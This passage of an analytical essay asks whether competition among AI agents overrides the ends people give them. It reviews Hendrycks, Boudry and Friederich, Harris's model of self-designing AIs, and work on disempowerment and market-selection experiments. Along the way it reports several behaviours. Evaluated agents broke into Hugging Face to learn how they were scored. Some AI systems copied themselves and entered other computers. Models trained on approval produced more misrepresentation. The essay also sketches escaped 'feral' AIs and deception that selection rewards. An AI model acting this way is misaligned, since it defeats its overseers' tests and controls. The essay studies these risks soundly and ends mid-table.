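Jon Elster thought this was far too generous. In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), he argued that a full explanation of this kind must show that the practice benefits some group, that the people responsible neither intend nor recognise the benefit, and that the benefit keeps the practice going through a causal loop that passes through the group. He complained that sociologists usually found a benefit and assumed the loop existed.

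A reliable correlation can still mislead. Suppose bakeries always install large ovens soon after large ovens would begin to save them money. This could be because the savings keep bakeries with large ovens in business. But growing towns could also make large ovens worthwhile and, separately, attract persuasive oven salesmen. Bakeries would then have bought the ovens even if the ovens had saved nothing. Cohen could reply that every causal claim faces this problem and that more evidence can solve it, such as evidence from towns that grew but had no salesmen. He seems right in principle, but historians of whole societies have few cases to compare, so Elster's demand for a mechanism is good advice.

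Elster's demand also reveals a gap in explanations that appeal to the interests of a class. Suppose a hundred bakers benefit from unemployment because it keeps wages low. If one of them dismisses a useful worker, she loses 10 in output, and the slight fall in wages saves every baker 1. She is 9 worse off, while each of her rivals is 1 better off. If all hundred did the same, each would be 90 better off. The practice would greatly benefit bakers as a group, but competition among them would discourage it. Anyone who says that unemployment exists because it is useful to employers needs a mechanism other than competition, such as an employers' association or a government that acts for them.

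When a method benefits the firm that uses it, competition is the best candidate for the mechanism that keeps it in use, because the extra profit can preserve and spread the method without anyone understanding why. Elster took the economists' argument about firms as an example of how this feedback loop could be complete, though he doubted, much as Winter had, that selection works fast enough to take effect before conditions change.

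Each link needs its own evidence. The Italian and French data that Bottazzi, Dosi and colleagues studied suggest that the link from profit to growth is often weak. The Staffordshire potters' petition is better evidence that competition preserved one particular practice, long hours for children.

### When does a firm have a goal?

Even a complete loop explains only why a practice lasts; it does not give the firm a goal. Biologists nevertheless often describe organisms as agents whose goal is survival or reproduction and whose traits are strategies for reaching it. Samir Okasha, in *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), calls this agential thinking and asks when it is justified.

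He distinguishes treating an organism as an agent from talk of "Mother Nature", which treats selection itself as the agent and which he regards with more suspicion. He argues that the first can be reasonable if the organism has what he calls unity of purpose. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains that this requires the organism's traits to serve a single overall goal, normally its own fitness. Organisms usually meet this condition, so they are better examples of agents than genes or groups.

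Some DNA spreads even though it harms the reproduction of the organism that carries it. Certain house mice carry a stretch of DNA called the *t* haplotype. A male with one copy passes it to around nine-tenths of his young instead of half, although mice with two copies are often sterile or die before birth. Assuming that everything in the mouse serves the mouse's reproduction would therefore lead to the wrong prediction.

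Suppose a loaf costs a bakery 2 to make, and the sales manager earns 0.20 for every loaf she sells. She gets a large order by cutting the price to 1.90. The bakery loses 0.30 a loaf after paying her, but she is better off. An economist who treated the bakery as a single agent pursuing profit could not explain the order without looking at her contract.

The cells of an animal's body mostly have no future apart from the animal, whereas employees can take another job when the bakery closes. Whatever unity of purpose a firm has therefore comes largely from contracts, supervision and loyalty, which people have to establish. Competition may favour firms that do this well, and it can be useful to treat profit as the goal of those firms. Treating a whole market as an agent is much harder to justify, since the baker, the miller and the piano teacher in the earlier example had no common goal.

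In this kind of thinking, an organism's goal is also one a biologist attributes to it. A mouse wants food and a mate, and has no concept of fitness. Likewise, the baker wants to pay for piano lessons, even if it may be useful to predict her prices as if she cared only about profit.

Selection can still change what people aim at. If owners who care most about money last longer and choose successors like themselves, that aim will become more common among owners. But this requires aims to vary, affect survival and be passed on, which are Lewontin's conditions for selection on any trait. When owners can stay in business with any of several aims, competition doesn't eliminate any of them.

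### From "it survives" to "it is better"

Suppose competition did make everyone in a trade aim at profit. One could still ask whether they had any good reason to.

Thomas Huxley, Darwin's best-known defender, warned against confusing the fittest with the best in his lecture *Evolution and Ethics* (1893). The word "fittest" suggests "best", but what is fittest depends on conditions. If the northern hemisphere grew cold again, the fittest plants might be lichens and the microscopic organisms that turn snow red. Huxley thought that moral progress depended on resisting natural selection, and added that thieves and murderers follow nature as much as philanthropists do.

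In *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore argued that survival does not establish goodness, mainly against Herbert Spencer, who had treated more evolved conduct as better conduct. The survival of the fittest, Moore wrote, is "merely the survival of the fittest to survive". He argued that whatever natural property someone identifies with goodness, it remains an open question whether things with that property are good. Someone who knows that a method has survived can therefore still sensibly ask whether it is any good.

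Moore's open-question test does not show, as he hoped, that being good and being able to survive are different properties. People could once sensibly ask whether water was H₂O, even though it was. But anyone who believes that being good and being able to survive are the same property has to argue for it, and the example of the lichens counts against them.

Survival can give people reasons if they already want something. A potter who wanted to stay in business in 1862 had a reason to work children for as long as his rivals did. If he cared about the children, he had a reason to ask Parliament to stop all potters from doing so. Both reasons came from the same facts about competition, combined with different wants. Dennett made a related point in his exchange with Fodor, that we cannot learn directly from science what is wrong with us, but we can learn from it which of the things we might want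 to be are possible for us.

Survival can also be evidence that a method is good by some other standard, if meeting that standard affects survival. The strength of the evidence depends on the test. Foster and colleagues' estimates imply that lasting five years is very weak evidence of a plant's productivity, so measuring productivity directly would be a much better way to identify productive plants.

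A subsidy can change which method survives without making either method better. With labour at 20 an hour and fuel at 30 a unit, method A uses 2 units of fuel and costs 260 a batch, while method B uses 5 units and costs 270. If the government pays 5 towards each unit of fuel, A's cost falls to 250 and B's to 245. If the price of a batch then settles at 247, A's users lose 3 on every batch and begin to close, while B's users make 2.

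The subsidy explains why B spreads, but B's most specific function is still to make bread, and its users may be aiming at anything from wealth to feeding the town. While the subsidy lasts, users who want to stay open have a reason to use B. When it ends, they lose that reason, and A will come back if anyone still knows how to use it. Neither method has changed, so it would be strange to say that B was the better method during the subsidy and the worse one afterwards, unless "better" means only "cheaper for its user".

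Subsidies can even change what a method is for. In 2012 Northern Ireland opened a scheme to businesses that paid them more for each unit of heat from wood pellets than the fuel cost. An owner could make money by heating an empty building, and an anonymous letter in 2016 alleged that one farmer was doing so. If such a practice spread because it brought in payments, bringing in payments would be its function and warmth would be a by-product, like the green color of the smallest balls in Sober's example.

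A method that wins because of a subsidy may still be the better one. In the baking example, taxpayers give B's users 25 a batch to make bread in a way that costs 10 more. But bakers who breathe flour dust can get asthma. Suppose neither wages nor the law makes employers pay for that harm. If each hour of work does 3 of damage to a baker's lungs, the full cost of a batch is 290 with A and 288 with B, so B is better by this standard and the subsidy has corrected a mistake. If the damage is only 2 an hour, the costs are 280 and 282, and A is better. The same bakeries open and close in both cases, so their survival cannot show which figure is right.

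## Will selection among AI agents override the ends people give them?

An oven has no aims, so when competition spreads one kind of oven, the only ends involved are those of the people who use it. An AI agent is a program that works towards a goal people give it, such as buying flour for a chain of bakeries, and chooses most of the steps itself. But if people keep copying the agents that do well and dropping the rest, they may end up with agents whose habits, or even goals, nobody asked for.

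### Hendrycks's two premises

Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that selection among AI agents is likely to override the ends people give them. His premises are that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. Together they suggest that the most influential AIs will be selfish, even if some developers build AIs that are not.

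To support the first premise, Hendrycks argues that AIs meet Lewontin's three conditions. AIs vary because an army, a company and a household want different things from them. They resemble their predecessors because developers copy programs, build each version on the last and reuse data and training methods. They spread at different rates because users adopt some and abandon others.

The argument from selection was weakest on heredity when the competitors were firms, but a company can copy a program exactly in minutes. Hendrycks adds that many generations of AIs could pass in one human generation. Winter's and Elster's doubts about the speed of selection therefore apply less strongly to AI agents.

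Competition between companies and between armies is supposed to keep the process going. A company starts by checking everything its agent does. After months without finding a mistake, it stops paying for the checks. Later it gives the agent vaguer goals, a bank account and perhaps the power to hire and fire, and rivals that refuse to do the same fall behind.

Hendrycks calls behaviour "selfish" if it helps an agent spread at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends this. Lions that kill a rival's cubs are selfish in this sense. In his main example for AI, one company tells its agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent not to get caught breaking it. The second agent has more options, so Hendrycks expects it to do better.

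Whether the second agent does better depends on the penalty. Suppose it can make an extra 4 a week by cheating, and inspectors catch it one week in twenty. With a fine of 50, cheating costs it 2.5 a week on average, so it comes out 1.5 ahead. With a fine of 100, cheating costs 5 and the honest agent does better. Hendrycks's conclusion therefore depends on weak enforcement as well as competition, and people can strengthen enforcement by raising the fine.

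Hendrycks's definition of selfishness also covers too much. He says that an AI that takes over someone's job often behaves selfishly, but by that standard Marx's stone-breaking machine did too. An agent can spread by doing exactly what its owner wants while harming someone else, and in that case selection hasn't overridden the owner's end. Deceiving the owner or resisting being switched off would be much more serious, and needs a separate argument. Hendrycks begins one by observing that an AI can spread because it is useful or because it only appears useful, which is how alum spread through London's bread.

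### Breeding for obedience

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AIs meet Lewontin's three conditions. But they point out that dogs do too, and breeders have made many kinds of dog meek and obedient by killing the ones that bit people or refusing to breed from them. Boudry and Friederich argue that we can't predict which traits will win from the three conditions without knowing who does the selecting.

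Biologists usually count a population as domesticated if people control its reproduction. By this test, AIs are domesticated, since people decide which ones to develop and release, as OpenAI did with GPT-5. Boudry and Friederich also use Godfrey-Smith's idea that evolution can be more or less Darwinian. In the most Darwinian cases, small undirected changes pass from a few parents to their offspring. AI development is less Darwinian because developers can redesign a system from scratch, borrow from any competitor and predict some of the effects of their changes.

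Domesticated doesn't mean safe, as they acknowledge. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could select the deadliest AI.

Hendrycks would reply that competition leaves the breeders no choice. Boudry and Friederich answer that aviation and nuclear power, both dangerous technologies, became safer while companies and countries competed. Passengers cared about safety, regulators enforced it, and accidents could ruin a company. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed the airline's poor security and contributed to its bankruptcy.

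The aviation example shows that competition need not erode safety, but aviation is a favourable case because crashes are public and kill the airline's own customers. A company whose purchasing agent cheats suppliers may never find out, and may not object if it does. Buyers have good reason to select agents that obey them, but much less reason to select agents that treat other people well. Domestication therefore protects the ends of whoever selects the agents, just as the market for furnaces served the foundry better than its neighbours.

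Boudry and Friederich mention two other differences. AI can go wrong in many more ways than a reactor can, and even its developers don't understand its inner workings well. They reply that farmers bred plants and animals for thousands of years without knowing about genes. This usually worked, although potato breeders sometimes produced poisonous varieties.

Boudry and Friederich argue that deception can't explain how AI agents would evolve selfishness, because an agent that understands what its developers are selecting for and hides its real aims until it's safe to show them must already be selfish. For selection to produce selfishness, AIs would have to become gradually more selfish over many generations without any developer noticing and correcting it. Boudry and Friederich know of no good reason to expect that.

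Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that selection could produce dangerous agents if AIs began copying themselves without supervision and competing for money and computing time. Such AIs would have "gone feral", like a pet that escapes and breeds in the wild. But they suspect that highly intelligent AIs would plan their own evolution rather than submit to a blind process. Intelligent AIs could not plan the effects of competition, however, unless they could make agreements that held. The Staffordshire potters had plenty of foresight, but each could plan only his own business, not what competition did to the trade.

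### What an explicit model shows

In 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen complained that people who predicted catastrophe from AI had not produced a formal model of how it would happen, whereas climate scientists had produced such models for global warming. To build a model, the people predicting catastrophe would have to state their assumptions, and others could then check which ones mattered.

Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, supplies a model of one part of the problem. Programs in it design their own successors, while people decide how much computing power each program's successors get. Let yₘ(t) be the amount of program m in generation t. Its fitness, fₘ, is the computing power people allow its successors, and Qₙₘ is the probability that it designs program n. The amount of program n in the next generation is then

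yₙ(t + 1) = Σₘ Qₙₘ fₘ yₘ(t)

People control f but not Q. DNA mutations are small and roughly reversible, but an AI may design something very unlike itself, so Harris assumes that a lineage never returns to an earlier program.

A program's own fitness can be a poor guide to how many descendants it will have in the long run. Suppose program X has a fitness of 4, but all its descendants have a fitness of 1. Program Y and all its descendants have a fitness of 2. If the two start in equal amounts, X's line is twice as large as Y's after one generation and the same size after two. After ten, Y's line has grown to 1,024 times its original size and X's line is still at 4 times, so Y's line makes up over 99 percent of the total. Harris shows that the long-run winner is the line with the highest geometric average growth per generation, the same kind of average as for the gambler following the Kelly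 rule.

Fitness does not have to rise either. If every program designs a single successor that is slightly worse than itself, people have nothing better to select. Harris proves that if fitness has a ceiling and every program has some fixed chance of leaving a "locked" copy, which preserves its design, fitness climbs to the highest level the programs can reach.

The highest fitness is good for people only if they reward the right things. Harris considers a case where a program's fitness is the sum of its real usefulness and its success at deceiving the people who judge it, so evolution favours both. The two can conflict. Suppose program P does work worth 7 and looks exactly that good, while program Q does work worth 6 but makes it look worth 9. If both lines start at the same size and keep their designs, and people allot computing power in proportion to how good the work looks, Q's line will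 be about 12 times as large as P's after ten generations. The average quality of the work will have fallen, even though people controlled every copy.

This weakens Boudry and Friederich's argument that deception presupposes selfishness. Q can deceive without wanting anything, because its ancestors may have made work look good by accident and the judges then selected for it. Their argument does show that the judges must keep missing the difference between good work and work that only looks good, because once they notice it they can select against the deception.

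Harris suggests rewarding programs for their performance on well-defined tasks rather than for the impressions they make on people. That should help with flattery, but somebody still has to choose the task, and RAND's analysts never found a measure of bombing that everyone accepted. Agents can also interfere with the test. In July 2026 OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, concluded the next month that they seemed to have done so mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. This behaviour matters even if selection over generations didn't produce it, because an agent that can reach the scorer can spoil even an objective test.

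The model meets only part of Cowen's demand. It has an explicit mechanism but no estimates from real AI systems, so it can't be used to estimate how likely a catastrophe is. Its programs don't communicate or respond to one another, so it leaves out the effects that made competition among firms so hard to predict. It also assumes that people keep control of the computers.

### The exchange of 2026

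In April 2026, virus evolution researcher Viktor Müller, AI researcher Luc Steels and theoretical biologist Eörs Szathmáry questioned that assumption in *Evolvable AI*. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises in an open environment. They worry that AI is moving from the first towards the second. They also think AI could become dangerous long before it matched human intelligence, as Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) reports.

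Small digital ecosystems already exist. In one called Tierra, short programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Parasitic programs evolved, followed by programs that were parasites of those parasites. This is good evidence that selection without a breeder can produce selfish programs, though researchers kept the programs inside a closed system.

Müller and colleagues' main example from current AI is the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which coding agents rewrite themselves and the better versions produce more new versions. Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that people chose the coding tests used to judge the versions, so the process is still selective breeding. He seems right about this case.

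They disagree more deeply about whether breeding itself stays safe. Farmers select cows for milk, which doesn't help cows escape human control. Müller and colleagues point out that developers select AIs for cognitive ability, the advantage that lets people stay in control. Boudry answers that chess programs have become far better than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. But chess programs are skilled only at chess. An agent that can find weaknesses in computer systems has the skill it would need to get past its controls, whatever its reason for trying, even though ability doesn't itself create a wish to escape.

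Müller and colleagues also think Boudry and Friederich picture a single breeder in charge. Some developers publish models that anyone can download and change, and the people who change them may select for attention, speed or the ability to get past filters. Boudry replies that selection by many people is still breeding. Medieval farmers had no central plan either, and a wide variety of wants should make it less likely that all AIs evolve in one direction. This holds as long as those wants have little in common, but spammers, traders and hobbyists might all prefer an agent that keeps running when somebody tries to stop it.

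Boudry says that when people select AIs to be addictive, the harm comes from human aims such as profit, as it did with cigarettes. This correctly holds people responsible, but it also implies that human selection can turn AI against most people's ends whenever that is profitable for those doing the selecting.

Both sides expect escaped AIs to be hard to eliminate, because removing the ones that are easy to find leaves the others to multiply. Antibiotics select for resistant bacteria in the same way. Suppose a program makes 50 copies of itself each week and then stops, and defenders delete 99 percent of the copies. On average half a copy survives, so the program dies out. If defenders delete only 97 percent of a variant's copies, an average of 1.5 survive, and a single program could have more than 3,000 descendants after 20 weeks.

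Boudry expects a long arms race, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, rather than a final defeat for people. He notes that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. A reader of his essay added that feral dogs keep many of the traits people bred into them, so escaped AIs might stay fairly docile for a while. These are sensible reasons to doubt a sudden catastrophe. But parasites depend on their hosts, whereas escaped AIs would need people only as long as people ran the power stations and repaired the computers.

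The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which had published the original paper, then printed a shorter version of Boudry's criticism with a reply. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, argue that breeders can judge a complex AI only by how it behaves, so tests may miss a rare but disastrous failure. They add that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit instructions and broken into other computers to do so. They accept that evolution did not cause this copying, but think the copying could make an ecosystem possible. Because the stakes are so high, they want regulators to act before scientists are certain.

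In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry objects that caution can kill people too. Several countries suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine during the COVID pandemic over fears of blood clots, although COVID caused far more clots than the vaccine did. He also denies that today's chatbots really deceive anyone. In biology, a deceiver gains something that helps its kind spread, but he thinks a chatbot's future does not depend on how well it deceives.

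This last claim is too strong. Boudry himself says that companies, regulators and consumers have pushed AIs to be helpful to the point of flattery. If users prefer a flattering chatbot and its maker builds the next version to please them, flattery helps that kind of chatbot spread. He argues more convincingly that developers retrain systems when they discover deception, which makes obvious deception a disadvantage.

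Boudry still supports a ban on releasing AI agents that can replicate themselves. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) argue that any such rule would in practice need a way to measure when a system has moved from breeding towards an ecosystem. They propose assessing the whole system around an AI model, since a harmless model could become part of one that copies, varies and selects.

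### Can good values compete?

In a 2025 talk called *Can Goodness Compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks whether good values would survive centuries of competition, even if people learned to give AIs whatever values they liked.

This question covers three worries. People might lose to AIs because human bodies and brains are slow and expensive. Careful developers might lose to careless ones because checking an AI takes time. Good values might lose even among AIs that do exactly what their owners want, because an agent whose only goal is to expand will put all its resources into expanding. Better oversight of each agent would help with the second problem but not with the third.

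One reply is that agents with good values can copy whatever strategy is winning and spend the proceeds later. The AI researcher Paul Christiano called this the strategy-stealing assumption in 2019. Suppose Dora wants to build hospitals and Emil wants only to own as much as possible. Each has AIs that can double their owner's wealth every ten years, and Dora starts with 90 percent of the total. If she reinvests everything, as Emil does, she keeps her 90 percent for as long as she likes and can then build many hospitals. If she spends a tenth of her wealth at the end of every decade, it grows by a factor of 1.8 per decade while Emil's doubles, and he catches up after about 210 years.

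So an agent's values need not affect its chances, provided it is willing to wait. Patience mattered in the same way for traders with correct beliefs.

The reply fails if Dora can't wait. If she cares specifically about the people who are ill today, saving for later patients is no substitute, because today's patients will be dead in 200 years. Waiting may not help the later patients either, because Emil begins to catch up once she begins to spend. She can spend everything at once, but then Emil controls what happens afterward. She needs the competition to end at some point, for example through a division of resources that both sides can enforce.

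Sometimes a good agent would object to the winning strategy itself. A potter who copied his rivals by working children for long hours would harm those children even if he planned to be kind when he retired. Emil could also threaten Dora's patients to make her give way, while her values would stop her from threatening anyone in return.

Some ends can also be harder to copy than others. It may be harder to build an AI that pursues good hospitals than one that pursues a larger account balance, and harder to tell whether the next version still has the same goal. If Dora has to spend 2 percent of her wealth each decade on these checks and Emil spends nothing, she falls behind in the long run, although much more slowly.

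Strategy-stealing therefore works only if values survive copying, rivals have similar abilities and the contest eventually stops. An agreement strong enough to stop the contest would have to bind everyone, and whoever enforced it would have more power than any of the competitors. The Staffordshire potters already had such an authority in Parliament, which they could ask to change the rules.

### Cooperation that leaves people out

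Beren Millidge, another AI researcher, argued in December 2025 that competition might be less hostile to good values than this suggests. Competition produced human beings, who trade, keep promises and care about strangers. If the conditions that produced those values also hold among AIs, competition could make AIs cooperative in ways people would recognise.

Cooperation can succeed in the prisoner's dilemma when players meet repeatedly. It lost when they met once at random, but suppose two players meet again with probability d after each round, and each stops cooperating for good if the other defects. If both cooperate, each gets 3 a round, for an expected total of 3/(1 − d). A player who defects gets 5 once and then 1 a round, for an expected total of 5 + d/(1 − d). Cooperation gives a higher expected total whenever d is above one half.

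AIs might be better at this than people. They could keep perfect records of past dealings, and perhaps inspect one another's programs before making an agreement. Copies of one program might often deal with one another, and in the earlier model, cooperation can win when agents of the same type meet often enough.

But the calculation works only if the other player can retaliate. Suppose an AI gets 5 by taking something from a person and can then earn 3 a round by trading with other AIs. It gains 2 by defecting, however likely it is to meet that person again. A society of AIs could be fair and trustworthy among themselves and still have no reason to include people. The American settlers who disregarded Indigenous ownership of land, for example, had elaborate property rules among themselves.

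Hendrycks similarly argues that once AIs are better than people at everything, they may gain nothing from working with us. Mixed groups often make better decisions than experts, he writes, but a jury of adults and toddlers is not more accurate than a jury of adults.

AIs might rely on the same laws as people, which offers some hope. Courts protect the savings of retired people who no longer produce anything, partly because everyone else wants their own savings to be safe. If AIs held property under those laws, confiscating a person's house would set a precedent that other AIs might fear. This protection would last only while the AIs saw people's property as the same kind of thing as their own. Millidge's case also depends on there being many agents of roughly similar strength who expect to meet again. An agent that could defeat all the others would have little need for a reputation.

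### Institutions that no longer need people

Jan Kulveit, David Duvenaud and four colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose their influence without any AI breaking a rule. They think companies, states and cultures have served people fairly well partly because these institutions depended on them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. If AIs can fill those roles, the institutions can prosper without people.

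Suppose a government spends 10 a year per citizen on schools and clinics, and this raises tax revenue by 12 while people do the work. The government gains 2, which it can spend on competing with its neighbours. If AIs do most of the work, the extra revenue might fall to 2, and the government would lose 8 per citizen. A rival that closes its schools and clinics could then put that money into data centres or weapons, even if every AI in both countries does exactly what officials ask.

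This argument doesn't require AIs to vary or reproduce, because selection acts on companies and states. Nor does it require AIs to be selfish, because obedient AIs would make people easier to replace. Most of Boudry and Friederich's objections to Hendrycks therefore don't apply to it.

The argument's weak point is that competition rarely eliminates states, so a government that can afford schools may keep them because its citizens want them. Citizens could also own shares in the companies that run the AIs. Norway has drawn part of its income from oil for decades and is still a democracy, although oil money makes a government less dependent on taxing its people.

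Kulveit and colleagues answer that these protections depend on one another. Voters can keep wealth widely shared, but wealth also influences how people vote, and AIs may write more and more of what people read and hear, which affects both. Norway had a well-established democracy before it found oil. Likewise, a country would do best to settle who owns the machines, and who can vote on them, while it still needs its workers.

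### Accepting the verdict

All these writers would count the loss of human ends as a bad outcome, but the British philosopher Nick Land does not. In his essay *Meltdown* (1994) he wrote, "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future", and he did not ask anyone to prevent it.

In his later blog essays, Land argues that an intelligence that works on improving itself will outcompete one that puts its intelligence to some other use, so in the long run self-improvement is the only goal that lasts. He therefore rejects the view, held by many researchers, that an AI could combine any level of intelligence with any goal. He also argues that every ultimate purpose nature has produced began as something useful that grew beyond its use. On this view, the ends people think of as higher are tools whose original purpose has been forgotten.

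That account of where ends come from may well be right, but it counts against his conclusion. If an animal can come to love something beyond its usefulness, selection produces creatures whose aims differ from what it rewarded. People enjoy music whether or not it ever helped their ancestors survive, and learning that it didn't would not by itself give them a reason to give it up.

Land also assumes that competition never ends, that nobody can oversee it, and that it rewards intelligence. But bacteria have lasted far longer than any intelligent animal, and in Harris's model fitness can fall from one generation to the next. Which agents win depends on the conditions, and people still set some of those, such as the fine for cheating. Anyone whose only end was whatever selection favors would therefore have to change their view of honesty when the fine increased.

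## What happens when AI agents are put under market selection?

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) put AI agents in a market where those that lost money disappeared and the instructions of profitable ones spread. Most arguments about selection among AI agents rest on comparisons with dogs, bacteria or aircraft rather than on experiments like this one.

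### Twenty agents and two payment rules

Each population had 20 agents, all running on the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6. They differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before it sees a task. In each round, all 20 got the same arithmetic problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936), and the numbers changed between rounds. The agents had a tool for submitting answers but no calculator.

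Each agent started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, it was fined 500 for each wrong answer. In the other, it was not fined for errors but paid 1 unit for every token it wrote (a token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one). An agent whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt, and its replacement received an altered copy of a prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors. Claude also made these alterations, under an instruction to rewrite the prompt "with variation". Neither the agents nor the rewriter was told what the market paid for, and the agents had no memory of earlier rounds.

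Pilgrim and colleagues designed the experiment to meet Lewontin's three conditions. For comparison, they also ran populations without selection, removing two agents at random each round and replacing them with altered copies of other randomly chosen agents. They ran each version ten times, for 25 rounds.

| Version | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens per answer, first round | Tokens per answer, last round |
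|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors fined | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Tokens charged | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| No selection | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

The rise to 67 percent without selection was not statistically significant, so it may be chance. Claude may also tend to add advice about being careful whenever it rewrites a prompt. In the Price equation, that tendency would belong to the last term, the change between parents and copies, and not to selection. It is therefore safer to compare the last rounds, where accuracy was significantly higher with fines than without selection, and significantly lower when tokens cost money. If Claude did tend to make prompts more careful, selection in the token market overcame that tendency.

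The typical agent ran at a loss in both markets at first. With fines, an agent breaks even when 80 percent of its answers are right, so one that is right 37 percent of the time loses an average of 215 a round and lasts about five rounds. In the token market, an agent breaks even at 100 tokens. The average was still 160 in the last round, so the typical agent was losing 60 a round and the population hadn't yet met even Alchian's standard of positive profit.

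Selection still narrowed the population. In eight of the ten token runs, all 20 final agents descended from a single starting agent. Their prompts contained lines such as "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory", while prompts in the other market included instructions to double-check calculations.

### Why accuracy collapsed when nobody priced it

Accuracy fell in the token market because it is correlated with token use, even though the market didn't reward wrong answers. Correlated traits change together under selection because they have a common basis. A language model without a calculator multiplies large numbers more reliably if it writes out the steps, and every step uses tokens. A prompt that forbids writing out the steps saves money but makes wrong answers more likely.

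Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between accuracy and token use was 0.82, so differences in token use accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in accuracy (0.82² ≈ 0.67). The correlation was nearly as strong without selection, at 0.78, so it came from the model, not the market. In Sober's terms, the market selected for short answers, and errors were a by-product because shorter answers tended to be less accurate, just as selecting the smallest balls in his example also selects green ones.

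The collapse depended on two features of the set-up. First, the agents had no calculator. With one, they could have given short, correct answers, and charging for tokens would probably have done little harm to accuracy. Second, the market paid the same for wrong answers as for right ones, as a buyer who never checks would.

Suppose a market charged agents for tokens and also fined them for errors. By the final averages, the careful agents used 283 more tokens per answer than the silent ones and made 84 fewer errors per hundred answers. They would do better than the silent agents once the fine exceeded about 337. But each answer would then cost them around 463 in tokens and fines, so the buyer would have to pay more than four times the original 100 to keep them in business. Pilgrim and colleagues haven't run such a market, though they suggest it as a follow-up.

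They also wrote both payment rules. The same model and copying method produced careful mathematicians under one rule and useless ones under the other, so selection did not supply its own standard. It did produce a result that was not specified in the token rule. A company that charged its agents for tokens would presumably want correct answers at low cost, but it could get wrong ones even though nobody in the company, and no agent, had aimed for that.

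Pilgrim and colleagues chose arithmetic because researchers already knew that writing out the steps improves it. A company could guard against a known link like this by checking the answers, but it might not know which other traits are linked in the models it uses.

### Training a model on approval

Buyers who cannot check a product often go by its description. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied what happens when a model learns from such buyers' choices. They trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for electronic goods, campaign statements for candidates and social media posts about news stories. A model wrote two versions for each item, and twenty simulated people, played by GPT-4o-mini with different personalities, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the version that most of them preferred. In a variant called text feedback,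 the model also learned to predict what the audience thought of both versions.

Each trained model then competed with its untrained self on 1,024 new items, while GPT-4o looked for false or harmful content. These are the results for text feedback:

| Task and model | Trained model's win rate | Content measured | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% |
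| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |

El and Zou's summary sounds more alarming, pairing a 6.3 percent increase in sales with 14 percent more deceptive marketing, a 4.9 percent gain in votes with 22.3 percent more disinformation, and a 7.5 percent gain in social media engagement with 188.6 percent more disinformation. The gains are percentage points above an even split, while the increases in deception are relative to low starting rates. The increase in deceptive marketing is about three extra misleading pitches per thousand. The social media result is much more serious, at about 31 extra false posts per thousand.

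The sales and election pairs also each combine figures from different training runs. The 6.3 percent gain in sales came from a version of Llama trained without text feedback, whose misrepresentation rose by only 5.7 percent. The election pair combines Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's figure for disinformation.

Many of the falsehoods were small. One pitch described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material, and one post put the deaths in a bombing at 80 when the article had reported at least 78. The models had instructions to stay truthful. A likely explanation is another pair of correlated traits, in that specific, vivid claims please readers, but a model that makes more of them also gets more wrong. The link isn't inevitable, since Llama's social media posts became both more popular and more accurate.

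The results also depend on how the audience is simulated. When El and Zou described the simulated people by age, income and education instead of personality, misrepresentation and populist rhetoric still rose on average, but election disinformation did not. Real people preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56 percent, almost exactly the same share as the simulated buyers.

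El and Zou trained their models on audience approval, which differs from survival in a population because no model went bankrupt or left copies. They kept the winning messages and changed the model to produce more like them, which Alchian would have called adaptation. The results are evidence for the assumption in Harris's model that judges who reward work for how good it looks can end up rewarding deception. They don't show that honest sellers would go out of business, because a pitch that wins 56 percent of comparisons leaves a rival with 44 percent of the customers.

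### When a successful line contains less successful copies

Agents often have rules to follow as well as a task to finish. In *Alignment by Socialization*, Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) ask what mix of task completion and rule-following selection favours. In one of their examples, someone asks an assistant to share a document with a recipient who may not be authorised to see it. Sending the document would complete the task but might break the rule against unauthorised sharing.

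Suppose that the environment rewards the task in 80 percent of generations and proper conduct in the other 20 percent. The agent can't tell which kind of generation it is in. All copies of the agent together form a lineage, and within a generation the environment rewards the same action for all of them. Each copy that took the rewarded action leaves two copies, and the rest leave none.

If a share f of the copies does the task, the lineage is multiplied by 2f in a generation that rewards the task and by 2(1 − f) in one that rewards conduct. Its long-run growth depends on the average logarithm of these factors:

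0.8 log 2f + 0.2 log 2(1 − f)

This is largest when f is 0.8, by the same arithmetic as the Kelly rule.

| Share of copies that do the task | Chance that a copy succeeds | Long-run growth of the lineage per generation |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | dies out |
| 95% | 77% | 5% |
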